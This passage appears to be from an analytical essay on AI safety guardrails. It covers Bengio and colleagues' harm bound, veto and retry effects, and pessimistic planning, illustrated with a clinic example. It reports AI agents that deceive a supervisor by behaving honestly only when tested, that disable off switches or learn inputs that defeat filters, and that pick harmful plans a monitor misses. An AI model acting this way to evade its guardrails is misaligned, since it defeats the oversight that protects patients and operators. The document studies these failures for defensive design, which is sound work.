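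In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that if such a process is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. This result is called Ville's inequality. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock on which no one can expect to make money. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling at that point.

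W starts at 1/P(τ*). Setting k to 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ · P(τ*). If α is smaller than δ · P(τ*), the true theory then always stays in the credible set. The highest estimate in the set is therefore at least the true risk, which proves the bound.

Statisticians use the same argument for other purposes. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses it to compute ranges for an unknown quantity that remain valid however often someone looks at the data. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the inequality as "quite tight" in practice, and the 2024 paper constructs a case that comes close to the limit. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1%, and the first observation has a 5% chance under the true theory but is certain under its only rival. The true theory's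 weight falls to about 0.05%, almost exactly δ · P(τ*). If the two theories make the same predictions from then on, its weight stays there.

The 5% is the chance that the bound fails at any point in the system's life. It also covers every action the agent might propose, so if the bound is calculated exactly, the agent cannot get around it by choosing its proposals cleverly. But failures are likely to come together, because if the true theory drops out of the set, the guardrail could underestimate many risks at once.

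The bound also applies to each action separately. If the clinic dispensed 100 packets, each with an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one injury would be over 99%. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on the Predictor, warn that many individually acceptable decisions could add up to a larger danger. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions, if designers can establish how the individual risks combine. A clinic that dispenses 10,000 packets a year and wants less than a 1% chance of an injury would need to set C at about one in a million.

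### The cost of a small prior

No one knows the true theory's prior, since no one knows which theory it is. A designer therefore has to assume a lower limit. If all the theories start out equally likely, the limit is simply one divided by their number. With δ at 5%, this gives:

| Number of equally likely theories | Upper limit on α |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.017 |
| 1,024 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 |

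The middle row matches the bandit experiment in the 2024 paper. Each of the 1,024 theories starts with a weight of about 0.001, so all of them begin in the credible set. Any theory in the set can block an action on its own, and it stays in the set until the evidence has cut its weight to about a twentieth of its starting value.

Unequal priors can make this much worse. Bengio and colleagues favour a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory's description. Suppose each extra bit halves the prior, and the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, about the length of twelve characters of text. Its prior is then around 2^−100, so α has to be below 4 × 10^−32. A false theory that takes only ten bits would start with a weight of about 0.001, and the evidence would have to shrink that weight by a factor of more than 10^28 before the guardrail could exclude the theory. Any realistic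 theory of a clinic would take far more than 100 bits.

The bound limits only underestimates of the probability of harm. A guardrail that assigned every action a 100% probability of harm would satisfy it, but the clinic would never dispense anything. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful, and they leave open how much this would restrict the agent.

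The problem may not go away with experience, because a vetoed action produces no data. If the guardrail stops every prescription that combines the two drugs, it may never receive the evidence that the combination is safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* includes a proof that the theories in its credible set eventually agree with the true one, but for the agent's predictions this agreement covers only the actions it takes. As one remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. For instance, a pharmacist could give the two drugs together under close supervision and add the results to the records.

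### Is the true theory on the list?

Everything so far has assumed realizability. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen without it, using a random process much like a coin toss. Suppose the coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, that heads come up 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. The system therefore assigns more than 99% probability to the 70% theory whenever heads are six ahead, and to the 30% theory whenever tails are six ahead. A fair coin will produce both leads repeatedly, so the system never settles on one theory, and much of the time it is highly confident in a false one.

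In the clinic, the real danger might be that the patient's kidneys clear the antibiotic slowly. If none of the three theories includes kidney function, the guardrail will still estimate a 1% risk after 20 patients and release the packet, however high the true risk is.

When the true theory is missing, the estimate is high enough whenever some theory in the credible set predicts at least as much harm as the true one would, even if for the wrong reasons. With i.i.d. data, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But "closest" here means best at predicting the records, and a theory could predict clotting tests almost perfectly while being badly wrong about bleeding.

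One response is to make the list of theories enormous. Bengio and colleagues (2026) allow theories written in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length, and argue that these could express every known scientific model. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* presents a similar view of a countable set of computable world models.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the harm bound, argues that checking realizability is circular. To know that the guarantee applies, someone must verify that the list contains a theory that correctly describes every detail of the world relevant to harm. For a system with open-ended tasks, this amounts to verifying that its world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. The note does not present this as a refutation and acknowledges that the paper states the condition openly.

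The objection has less force for narrow tasks. A pharmacist may be confident that one of several hundred dose-response curves is about right without knowing which one, and the bound usefully turns that confidence into a limit on risk. The objection does seem right for any system that people could build for open-ended work. A designer can add theories until the true one is almost certainly included, but its prior then becomes tiny and no one can calculate the posterior. A list short enough to use has to leave theories out, and someone must judge whether any of those omissions are dangerous.

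In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds that need only partial theories, much as a person facing a risky decision imagines particular ways it could go wrong. For the clinic, a partial theory might be that weak kidneys let the antibiotic build up until the patient bleeds, and it could leave out suppliers and staff. With such bounds, the prior would no longer need to give positive weight to a single model that is right about everything. The paper does not contain such a bound, however, and a guardrail with partial theories could still miss a danger that none of them covered.

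### Countable theories and a definition of harm

The list of theories also has to be countable. Suppose the guardrail allows the risk of bleeding to be any number between 0 and 1, with a smooth prior. Each exact value then has a prior probability of zero, so δ · P(τ*) is zero and no positive α is small enough. Rounding the risk to the nearest tenth of a percent makes the list finite again, but the true value probably lies between two entries, so realizability fails slightly. Statisticians have results for some smooth families of theories, but the harm bound does not yet cover those families.

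Each theory must also give a probability for H. The designer does not have to write a formal safety rule, but the system needs data that carry information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the source of those data to future work. Records of harm can also be wrong, which is a separate problem. An ambiguous definition of harm adds theories to the list. "Serious bleeding" could mean any bleeding that needs a hospital visit, or only bleeding that needs a transfusion. Combining each reading with each of the clinic's three theories gives six theories. If all six are equally likely, the upper limit on α falls by half.

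This keeps the guardrail from settling on one reading too early, but it does not show that the definition covers everything that matters. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people and say that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

### Computing the bound

A pharmacist could do the whole calculation on paper for three theories, and a computer could easily do it for 1,024. But there are about 10^30 possible descriptions of 100 bits. Computing an exact posterior would require checking each of them against all the data, so any practical guardrail has to approximate it.

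Bengio and colleagues propose *amortised inference*, training a neural network in advance to estimate the posterior. Most of the computation happens during training, so each later check is fast. In their 2025 proposal, they argue that more computing power should bring these estimates closer to the right answer, because the training objective has a single best solution.

The credible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. Suppose the guardrail estimates risk by drawing theories at random according to their weights. A theory with a weight of 0.00005 will turn up about once in 20,000 draws, and the guardrail would need about 60,000 draws for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. Missing this theory would lower an average by at most 0.005 percentage points. But if harm is certain under the theory, missing it could lower the maximum from 100% to almost nothing. The 2024 paper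 suggests training the network to look for theories that are both plausible and cautious. If that search misses the credible theory that gives the highest probability of harm, the estimate will be too low, and the error can't be detected from the estimate alone.

A margin can compensate for some of the error. If the guardrail's estimates are almost always within two percentage points of the exact value, the clinic can lower its threshold from 5% to 3%. The 2026 paper recommends such margins, and withholding an answer when uncertainty is large, but leaves measuring the error to future work. Knowing the average error would not be enough to set the margin, because an agent might learn to propose the actions whose risks the guardrail underestimates.

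The guardrail in the 2026 paper uses the Predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of harm, which averages over theories, instead of the maximum over a credible set. Bengio and colleagues state its safety guarantee relative to the posterior, not the true theory. The average is easier to compute, but it lacks the protection that the 2024 bound offers when a minority theory is right. After eight patients, a guardrail that applied a 5% limit to the average would release the antibiotic. If the interaction turned out to be strong, the 2026 guarantee would not cover the injury, because it excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data.

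## A guardrail outside the agent

The outside guardrail vetoes any proposed action whose estimated probability of harm is above the threshold C. The agent then has to try something else, do nothing or ask a person, and each of these fallbacks has its own risks. An agent that can predict vetoes may also change what it proposes and how often it asks.

### After a veto

The simplest fallback is to let the agent try again. In the experiment in Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper, the agent chooses from the actions that the guardrail has not rejected, and the episode ends if the guardrail rejects them all. Guardrails for language-model agents can also give the agent feedback, as in *OSGuard*. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the agent to call no tool if the request is harmful, and otherwise to propose a corrected call, which the guardrail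 checks again. The prompt does not include how serious the problem is, so the agent has to judge that.

Retrying gives the agent a chance to finish the task, but also more chances to do harm. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured this with an agent that ran commands in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. A second model scored the risk of each command, and a gate refused any command whose score was too high. They counted an episode as harmful if the agent executed a command that broke the sandbox's policy.

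| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate would refuse a command | 14% | 41% |
| Harmful episodes with no gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Harmful episodes if the first refusal ended the episode | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Harmful episodes when the agent could retry | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Retrying cancelled about 43% of the lenient gate's benefit and 27% of the strict gate's, even though these agents were not trying to evade the gate. Zhao and colleagues had decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could show that harm was at most 25%. The lenient gate would have passed if they had counted every refusal as the end of the episode, but it failed in live runs. A clinic that judged its guardrail by the number of vetoes could overestimate its benefit in the same way.

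Doing nothing has risks too. The off-switch game gives switching off a value of 0, but that is only a reference point, and a patient with an infection may get worse without an antibiotic. Stopping halfway through a task can be worse than never starting. For example, if the assistant cancels the patient's old antibiotic, which the guardrail allows, and then proposes a new one, which the guardrail vetoes, the patient is left without an antibiotic.

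The guardrail should therefore also estimate the risk of inaction, although this can leave it with no acceptable option. Suppose the worst credible theory gives a 40% chance of serious bleeding with the antibiotic, and another gives an 8% chance of a dangerous infection without it. With C at 5%, the guardrail would have to veto both giving and withholding the drug. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a guardrail could point towards the safest option, which here would be to withhold the drug. They also suggest handing over to a simpler AI that is guaranteed to stay within narrower bounds. The clinic could use a program that dispenses only a few drugs with well-known interactions, but this program could not help a patient who needed anything else.

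Asking a person takes up her time, and it helps only if she has the relevant facts. A doctor who has never heard of the interaction will learn little from the word "vetoed". A better message would give the risk of serious bleeding as 40% under one credible theory and 1% or less under the others. She could then choose another drug or order a test. The designer also has to decide in advance who has the final say if she still wants to go ahead.

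### What the agent can infer about θ

When a rational person switches the robot off in the off-switch game, the robot learns that U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, which also stops the robot but gives it no information about what the person wants. Many vetoes likewise provide little or no information about this.

Suppose the clinic's assistant assigns 82% probability to "speed matters most" and 18% to "cost matters most". The guardrail vetoes the antibiotic because of the possible interaction. It would have vetoed the drug whatever the clinic preferred, so Bayes' rule leaves the 82% unchanged. If the assistant treated the veto as a doctor's refusal, it might wrongly conclude that the drug was too expensive.

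Other vetoes contain information about θ because people chose what counts as harm. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the clinic mainly wants to prescribe fewer sedatives. It also thinks a clinic with that goal would have a 60% chance of listing large sedative orders as harmful, compared with 10% for any other clinic. If the guardrail vetoes a large sedative order because it is listed as harmful, the assistant's probability that the clinic has that goal rises from 20% to 60%, and if the guardrail allows the order, it falls to 10%. The accuracy of these inferences depends on the assistant's model of how the clinic wrote its specification.

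The assistant should at least learn something about the drugs when the guardrail vetoes the antibiotic. But an agent built on the standard assistance game cannot represent the possibility that the drugs interact, so it can only explain the veto as the guardrail's mistake. It may then look for a version of the same plan that passes, such as dispensing the two drugs in separate packets. To learn correctly from a veto, the agent would have to be uncertain about the world as well as about θ.

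The agent can also become far too confident in an action if it treats a guardrail's permission like a rational human's. In the example from the off-switch game, the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If a rational human lets the action go ahead, U must be positive, and the mean rises to 1.01. If a guardrail that blocks only actions with U below −1 lets it go ahead, the mean rises only to 0.64, and there is still a 26% chance that U is negative.

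### Why the agent asks less

A guardrail can also reduce the agent's reason to ask, even when the guardrail works perfectly. The same normal distribution shows how. The calculation is an illustration, not a published result, and it rests on several assumptions:

- The human is perfectly rational and knows U.
- The agent takes the guardrail into account when it plans.
- "Serious harm" means U below −1, and the guardrail tries to block exactly those actions.
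- A blocked action is worth 0, the same as switching off.

A perfect guardrail blocks the actions with the worst outcomes, which raises the value of acting immediately from 0.5 to 0.596. It doesn't change the value of waiting, because the human would have stopped those actions anyway. Δ, the incentive to defer, therefore falls from 0.198 to 0.102. If asking the human reduces the value of waiting by 0.15, the agent asks only when there is no guardrail.

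| Guardrail | Value of acting at once | Δ | Does the agent ask if asking costs 0.15? | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.198 | Yes | 0 |
| Perfect | 0.596 | 0.102 | No | 0 |
| Misses 10% of seriously harmful actions | 0.587 | 0.111 | No | 0.67% |
| Misses 50% of seriously harmful actions | 0.548 | just under 0.150 | No | 3.3% |

Without the guardrail, the human sees every proposal and stops all the harmful ones. With a guardrail that misses 10% of seriously harmful actions, the chance of serious harm rises from 0 to about 0.67%. Another 24% of the agent's actions have a U between −1 and 0, and these also go ahead without the human seeing them because the guardrail isn't designed to block them. A guardrail that misses half of the seriously harmful actions is still just accurate enough that the agent stops asking the human.

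A defender of this design could reply that the guardrail still raises expected value. After subtracting for the doctor's time spent on questions, the agent is worth 0.548 without a guardrail and 0.587 with the guardrail that misses 10%. The questions took a lot of the doctor's time, so the agent is right to ask fewer. This reply is correct under the stated assumptions, and asking fewer questions is not in itself a sign of failure.

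The reply fails if the agent greatly underestimates either the harm done by actions the guardrail misses or the guardrail's miss rate. The agent believes a seriously harmful action is worth about −1.4 on average. If the ones the guardrail misses are actually worth less than −7.2 on average, about five times as bad, the clinic would have been better off with no guardrail and an agent that asked, and a fatal bleed could easily be that bad. If the agent assumes a miss rate of 10% and the real rate is 60%, acting at once is worth 0.538, less than the original 0.548.

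The agent's belief about θ may be wrong too, and the doctor's answers were one way to discover that. An agent that plans ahead can account for the value of what it would learn from her, but only for the kinds of error its prior allows. Expected value may also be the wrong measure. The clinic presumably limited the probability of harm because it did not want small average gains to justify serious injuries. By that standard, raising the probability of harm from 0 to 0.67% is a loss, even if the average outcome improves.

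### Selection against the guardrail's errors

In the calculation above, the agent considered a single action. Most agents compare many, and a low miss rate then gives much less protection.

Suppose the clinic's assistant generates 1,000 plans for the week and 10 of them are harmful. The guardrail has a 5% chance of missing each harmful plan, independently of the others, and never blocks a safe one. If the assistant chose at random among the plans that passed, the chance of a harmful choice would be about 1 in 2,000. But if the harmful plans score highest, the assistant will choose one whenever at least one passes, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

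The agent could well score harmful plans highest, because leaving out a safety check often saves time or money, and errors in the agent's model can make a bad plan look excellent. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 proposal that an optimiser can find "false treasures" that exist only in an overconfident world model. Any harmful plan that passes the guardrail is one it misjudged, and the agent picks the highest-scoring plan that passes. The agent can therefore choose a harmful plan without knowing about the guardrail or wanting to evade it.

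| Harmful plans among those considered | Chance that at least one passes, with a 5% miss rate | Chance that at least one passes, with a 0.1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |

A better guardrail helps, but searching over more plans can cancel much of the improvement. The same problem affects guardrails that estimate risk on a continuous scale. If a plan's true risk is 10% and the guardrail's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the estimate will fall below a 5% threshold 0.6% of the time. With 100 such plans, the chance that at least one passes is 46%.

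Retrying after a veto is a similar search, done one plan at a time. If the guardrail's errors are independent, an agent that makes ten harmful attempts also has a 40% chance of getting one through. Often the errors won't be independent, because ten small variations on one plan may all fail or all pass, and the chance then stays near 5%. But if the variations pass, the agent can use the same weakness again.

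Objective uncertainty reduces the selection problem when a harmful plan looks bad under some values of θ. Suppose a plan saves a day by skipping the allergy check. The plan is worth 10 if only speed matters and −50 if the clinic cares more about safety, while the best safe plan is worth 6 either way. The agent will prefer the safe plan if it assigns more than about 7% probability to the objective that values safety. If this reasoning rules out eight of the ten harmful plans, the chance that at least one of the other two passes the guardrail is about 10% instead of 40%.

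Uncertainty about θ does not help with plans that look good under every value of θ, such as the antibiotic order. So it can remove many bad plans from the search but leave in those that depend on a false belief about the world.

### How learning agents respond to overrides

An agent can also adapt to its guardrail over many decisions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied reinforcement learning when something overrides the agent's chosen action. They extended the usual model with a function that gives the probability that each action is executed, based on the current state and the agent's whole policy (its rule for choosing actions). A guardrail is one such function, which might replace "dispense the packet" with "do nothing".

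They describe two ways an agent might try to avoid overrides. It can steer towards situations where overrides restrict it less, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also change its present choice to avoid triggering the override. The clinic's assistant might do the first by sending orders when the guardrail's connection is down, and the second by rewording a prescription.

Whether an agent learns to do this depends on the training algorithm. Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a small task. The agent first chose whether to work in a simulation or in reality, then either completed the job honestly or exploited a flaw in the reward for one extra point. Working in reality earned two more points. But if the agent chose reality, a supervisor tested its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real job and the agent lost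 three points.

| Algorithm | Overrides it takes into account | Behaviour it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw, and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | None | The same |
| Empirical Sarsa | Future ones only | Stays in the simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategies | All | Behaves honestly in the simulation, then exploits the flaw in reality |

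Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies, which search for the policy that earns the most reward, earned the most by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable even though they earn less, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

Ignoring overrides also has a disadvantage. In another task, the agent could disable an off switch. In a third, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. An agent that ignores a supervisor's interference will also ignore other changes to its actions, including those caused by damage to itself, unless the designer can treat the two differently.

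Langlois and Everitt also mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues that is closer to a real guardrail. In it, a learned filter blocked an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter.

An assistance-game agent that accounts for its guardrail when planning most resembles the evolution strategies, because it looks for whatever has the highest expected value after vetoes. Its objective of helping the clinic gives it a reason to respect a veto that it takes as evidence of harm, but also a reason to get around the guardrail if it judges the veto to be a mistake.

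The good results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may not carry over. The tasks were tiny, and the proofs require the learner to keep experiencing every action in every state. An agent never experiences the results of an action that the guardrail always vetoes. *Discovering Agents* (2022) also makes explicit that the agent in this model cannot base a decision on the result of the override, so the model does not cover an agent that reads the guardrail's feedback and revises its proposal.

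### A better agent can make the guardrail less useful

A guardrail can lose effectiveness even if the agent never learns about it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that could brake in an emergency. They saved five versions of the network during training and tested each on 2,400 trips, with and without the monitor, which stayed the same throughout.

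In ordinary traffic without the monitor, the second version crashed 0.50 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.29 times. But the monitor prevented 76% of the second version's crashes and only 57% of the fifth's, so with the monitor on, the fifth crashed slightly more often, at 0.125 times per kilometre compared with 0.120. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor but 18% more with it.

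This is probably because the driver learned to handle many of the situations in which braking would have helped, leaving a larger share of dangers that the monitor could not deal with. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a designer who assumed the monitor was as effective as before would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%. The simulated cars were far less safe than real ones, and the monitor still reduced crashes for every version. The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is.

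The same thing could happen in the clinic. Suppose the untrained assistant would propose 100 harmful packets a year. Eighty involve well-known interactions, of which the guardrail catches 95%, and twenty involve obscure ones, of which it catches 20%, so it catches 80% overall. If the assistant then learns to avoid nine tenths of the well-known interactions, the guardrail catches only about 41% of the harmful packets that remain. About 16 get through instead of 20, so patients are slightly safer, but a clinic relying on the old 80% figure would expect fewer than 6.

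A clinic would therefore need to test the agent and the guardrail together whenever either one changes. Old records may help little with this. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model in their agent, the new model reproduced none of the 99 logged episodes they tried.

### Three possible remedies

One remedy is to penalize the agent for each veto. In the normal example, if the guardrail misses 10% of seriously harmful actions, an agent that acts without asking expects a veto about 6% of the time. A penalty of slightly more than 0.64 per veto would make asking worthwhile again.

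The agent can also avoid the penalty by finding harmful plans that pass the guardrail. If two harmful plans were equally useful, it would now prefer the one that the guardrail is more likely to miss. The task with the supervisor already included a similar penalty, since the agent lost three points for an abort, and the evolution strategies avoided it by behaving well only in the simulation. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training a driver on its monitor's alerts would reduce the monitor's effectiveness further. The assistance game also depends on the agent and the human having the same reward, and a penalty makes their rewards differ. The penalty therefore seems the weakest of the three remedies, at least for an agent that searches hard.

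Another option is to leave the guardrail out of the agent's planning. The agent would then evaluate each action as if nothing could block it, Δ would return to 0.198, and the agent would ask when the penalty for asking is 0.15. The agent would also have no reason to search for plans that pass the guardrail. Harmful plans that happened to score well could still get through, but the agent's mistakes would show up as vetoes that people could see.

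This would make the agent's plans worse. It might arrange a week of treatment around a drug that the guardrail was certain to veto, and have no substitute in stock when that happened. It may also be hard to keep a capable agent from taking the guardrail into account, since it can notice that some packets never leave the pharmacy. Zhao and colleagues found that announcing the gate in the agent's prompt changed its behaviour. With the announcement, 181 of 400 episodes ended in an abort, more than predicted from logs of unannounced runs. Tests with a hidden guardrail may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves once it has found out about the guardrail.

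The clinic could instead make some questions compulsory, whatever value the agent puts on asking. If the agent in the normal example had to ask about everything, its value would return to 0.548. If a rule instead sent 40% of proposals to the doctor, including every harmful one, the questions would reduce the system's value by 0.06 on average, leaving 0.638, which is more than if the agent always asked or never did.

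No real rule would be that accurate, and choosing which proposals to review is the difficult part. If the rule relies on the guardrail's own risk estimates, it will skip the actions whose risks the guardrail underestimates. A safer rule would use features that the guardrail does not have to estimate, such as whether an order involves a new combination of drugs or a step that no one can undo. The clinic could also review some proposals at random. Reviewing a tenth of all proposals this way would reduce the rate of serious harm only from 0.67% to 0.60%. But in every 100 reviews the doctor would see about 24 actions with a U between −1 and 0, and her answers would help correct the agent's beliefs about θ.

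Compulsory questions look like the best of the three, because they do not depend on the agent's estimate of its own need for help. But they add little protection if the person who answers approves requests without reading them, or knows no more about the drugs than the assistant does.

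## Pessimism about the world inside the agent

The other way to combine the two designs is to build the caution into the agent's own planning. The agent still has a distribution over θ, but it judges each action by the worst theory in the credible set, so there is no veto for it to predict or get around. The decision rule must specify whether the agent averages over objectives before or after taking the worst theory, because the order can determine whether it asks a person or acts alone.

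### The order of the two steps

As before, R_τ(a; θ) is the expected reward of action a if theory τ is true and people want θ. An agent could score an action in at least three ways:

- The *average worst case*, Σ_θ P(θ) · min_τ R_τ(a; θ), finds the worst theory separately for each objective and then averages over objectives.
- The *worst average*, min_τ Σ_θ P(θ) · R_τ(a; θ), averages over objectives under each theory and then takes the lowest average. This is the formula given earlier for the inside arrangement.
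- The *double worst case*, min_θ min_τ R_τ(a; θ), takes the lowest value under any combination and ignores how likely each objective is.

Suppose the clinic's assistant is deciding whether to order from a new supplier. It assigns equal probability to "cost matters most" and "speed matters most", and it has two credible theories about the supplier.

| | Cost matters most | Speed matters most | Average |
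|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier is cheap but slow | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Supplier is fast but expensive | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Worst theory | 0 | 0 | |

The order is worth 2 on average whichever theory is true, so the worst average is 2. The average worst case and the double worst case are both 0. Suppose asking the head nurse to handle the order is worth 1 in every case. An agent that uses the worst average then places the order itself, while an agent that uses either of the other rules asks her.

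The worst average is 2, while the average worst case is 0, because the worst average treats what the clinic wants as unrelated to how the supplier behaves. This may be wrong. A clinic might put speed first because its suppliers are slow, or cost first because they are expensive. If the clinic's priority always matched the supplier's weakness in this way, the order would be worth 0. An agent that knew about the link could use a different distribution over θ for each theory.

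Judging actions by their worst average can also make the assistant avoid information. Suppose the nurse offers to tell the assistant which priority applies, and there is no penalty for listening. If she says "cost", the order is worth 4 or 0, so its worst case is 0. If she says "speed", its worst case is also 0. Either answer would make the assistant drop the order, which it valued at 2 before hearing her, and take the fallback worth 1. An assistant that can foresee this will prefer not to hear the answer.

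In the off-switch game, the incentive to defer, Δ, could not be negative when asking was free and the human was rational, but here it is −1. The average worst case avoids this problem for questions about θ, provided the answers give no evidence about the theories. The agent can still choose the same action after every answer, so an answer can only help. An agent that uses the worst average could also avoid the problem by committing to a complete plan before asking, but it would then have to follow that plan even when its later calculation favoured something else.

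The rules also rely on different assumptions. If the true theory is in the credible set, the worst average is never higher than the action's true expected reward as long as P(θ) is correct, while the double worst case requires only that the true objective be on the list. The double worst case therefore still gives a valid lower limit when the agent is badly wrong about how likely each objective is, which makes it the most cautious of the three rules.

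### Worst-case planning over objectives

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies pessimism to objectives and treats the effects of actions as known. In its main example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to meet only grass and dirt, but the robot comes across lava. If it took the written reward literally, it might drive straight through the lava.

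Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted. An objective is likely if the behaviour that the written reward produces in training would score well under that objective. The training map had no lava, so an objective that penalises lava fits as well as one that ignores it. The robot samples objectives from its posterior, plans for the worst case among them, and goes around the lava.

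The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered about 5% of the test maps. The robot avoided the lava reliably when its sensors labelled every type of terrain, and it also coped when it received 50 unlabelled numbers for each cell. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted the cells into dirt, grass and target, because some lava then looked like a target. The results on these small maps are encouraging, but no theorem guarantees safety, and the true objective must be close to one that the robot considers possible.

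Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also faced a question of order, because a robot can take the worst case once for a whole plan or separately at each step. Suppose a plan has two steps, worth 3 and −1 under one objective and −1 and 3 under another. The whole plan is worth 2 under both objectives, so its worst case is 2. The worst case for each step is −1, which gives a total of −2. The step-by-step version is more conservative and was much more robust in their tests. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample of objectives, and a single sampled objective rarely captures the worst case for every type of terrain.

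### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* takes the worst case over world models, each of which predicts rewards as well as observations. Two models can predict the same observations but different rewards, so the agent is pessimistic about uncertainty over both the world and the objective. Its rule resembles the double worst case, except that an objective and a theory enter the credible set as a pair, and only if the pair has enough weight.

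Pessimism could discourage the agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose an operator types the reward on a keyboard, and two models fit the data. In one, the reward measures how satisfied the operator is, and in the other, it is whatever number someone types. An ordinary Bayesian agent might find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard to learn which model is right. The pessimistic agent would judge that plan by the model in which satisfaction counts, and leave the keyboard alone. The paper offers this only as an informal argument.

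Its main safety theorem is about events that have never happened, such as the assistant deleting the clinic's allergy records. If the list of models is rich enough, then for any such event it contains a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No data can separate the two models until the event happens, so the ratio between their weights stays fixed. If the credible set is large enough to include the twin, any plan that deletes the records has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan, or lets the mentor act if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

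The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where β is the share of belief that the credible set must cover, w is the prior weight of the true model, and c is the twin's prior weight divided by the true model's. If w is one third and c is 1/1,000, the agent needs a β of about 99.998% to keep this probability below 5%.

Nobody has to define the event in advance or even recognise it when it happens, which is a major advantage over a guardrail with a written definition of harm. However, the theorem requires the true model to be on the list, and a program must be able to detect the event within limits on time and memory. The theorem also doesn't cover events that the mentor causes. The mentor chooses the action instead of approving the agent's plan, and choosing may be easier to do safely. A doctor, for example, might miss the danger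 in a complicated plan that she would never have come up with herself.

### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

Another line of work does not use a posterior. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what she would do. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding an irreparable error in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding one in all rounds. The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

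The first result is negative. If the rate at which an agent asks its mentor for help falls to zero over time, there are environments in which the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. For example, suppose patients vary along a single scale divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has its own safe action, and each wrong action adds a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million decisions has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. If half of those guesses are wrong, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 75,000.

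Two further assumptions make success possible. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The second, called *local generalization*, is that using the mentor's answer from a similar case increases the risk by at most a constant times the distance between the cases. The agent mostly follows the policy it has learned, but it asks the mentor whenever the nearest earlier case with the same recommended action is too far away. As the number of decisions grows, its rate of asking approaches zero, and so does the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

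Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to environments where the agent's actions can lead to states it can never leave. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's. The agent needs to measure distances between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

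These agents are pessimistic in that they treat every unfamiliar case as potentially dangerous. They never calculate a minimum over objectives or theories. They also have no distribution over θ, since they learn what the mentor does but not why. The 2024 guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so the agent doesn't need to know which outcomes count as catastrophic.

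### Kosoy's assistance proposal

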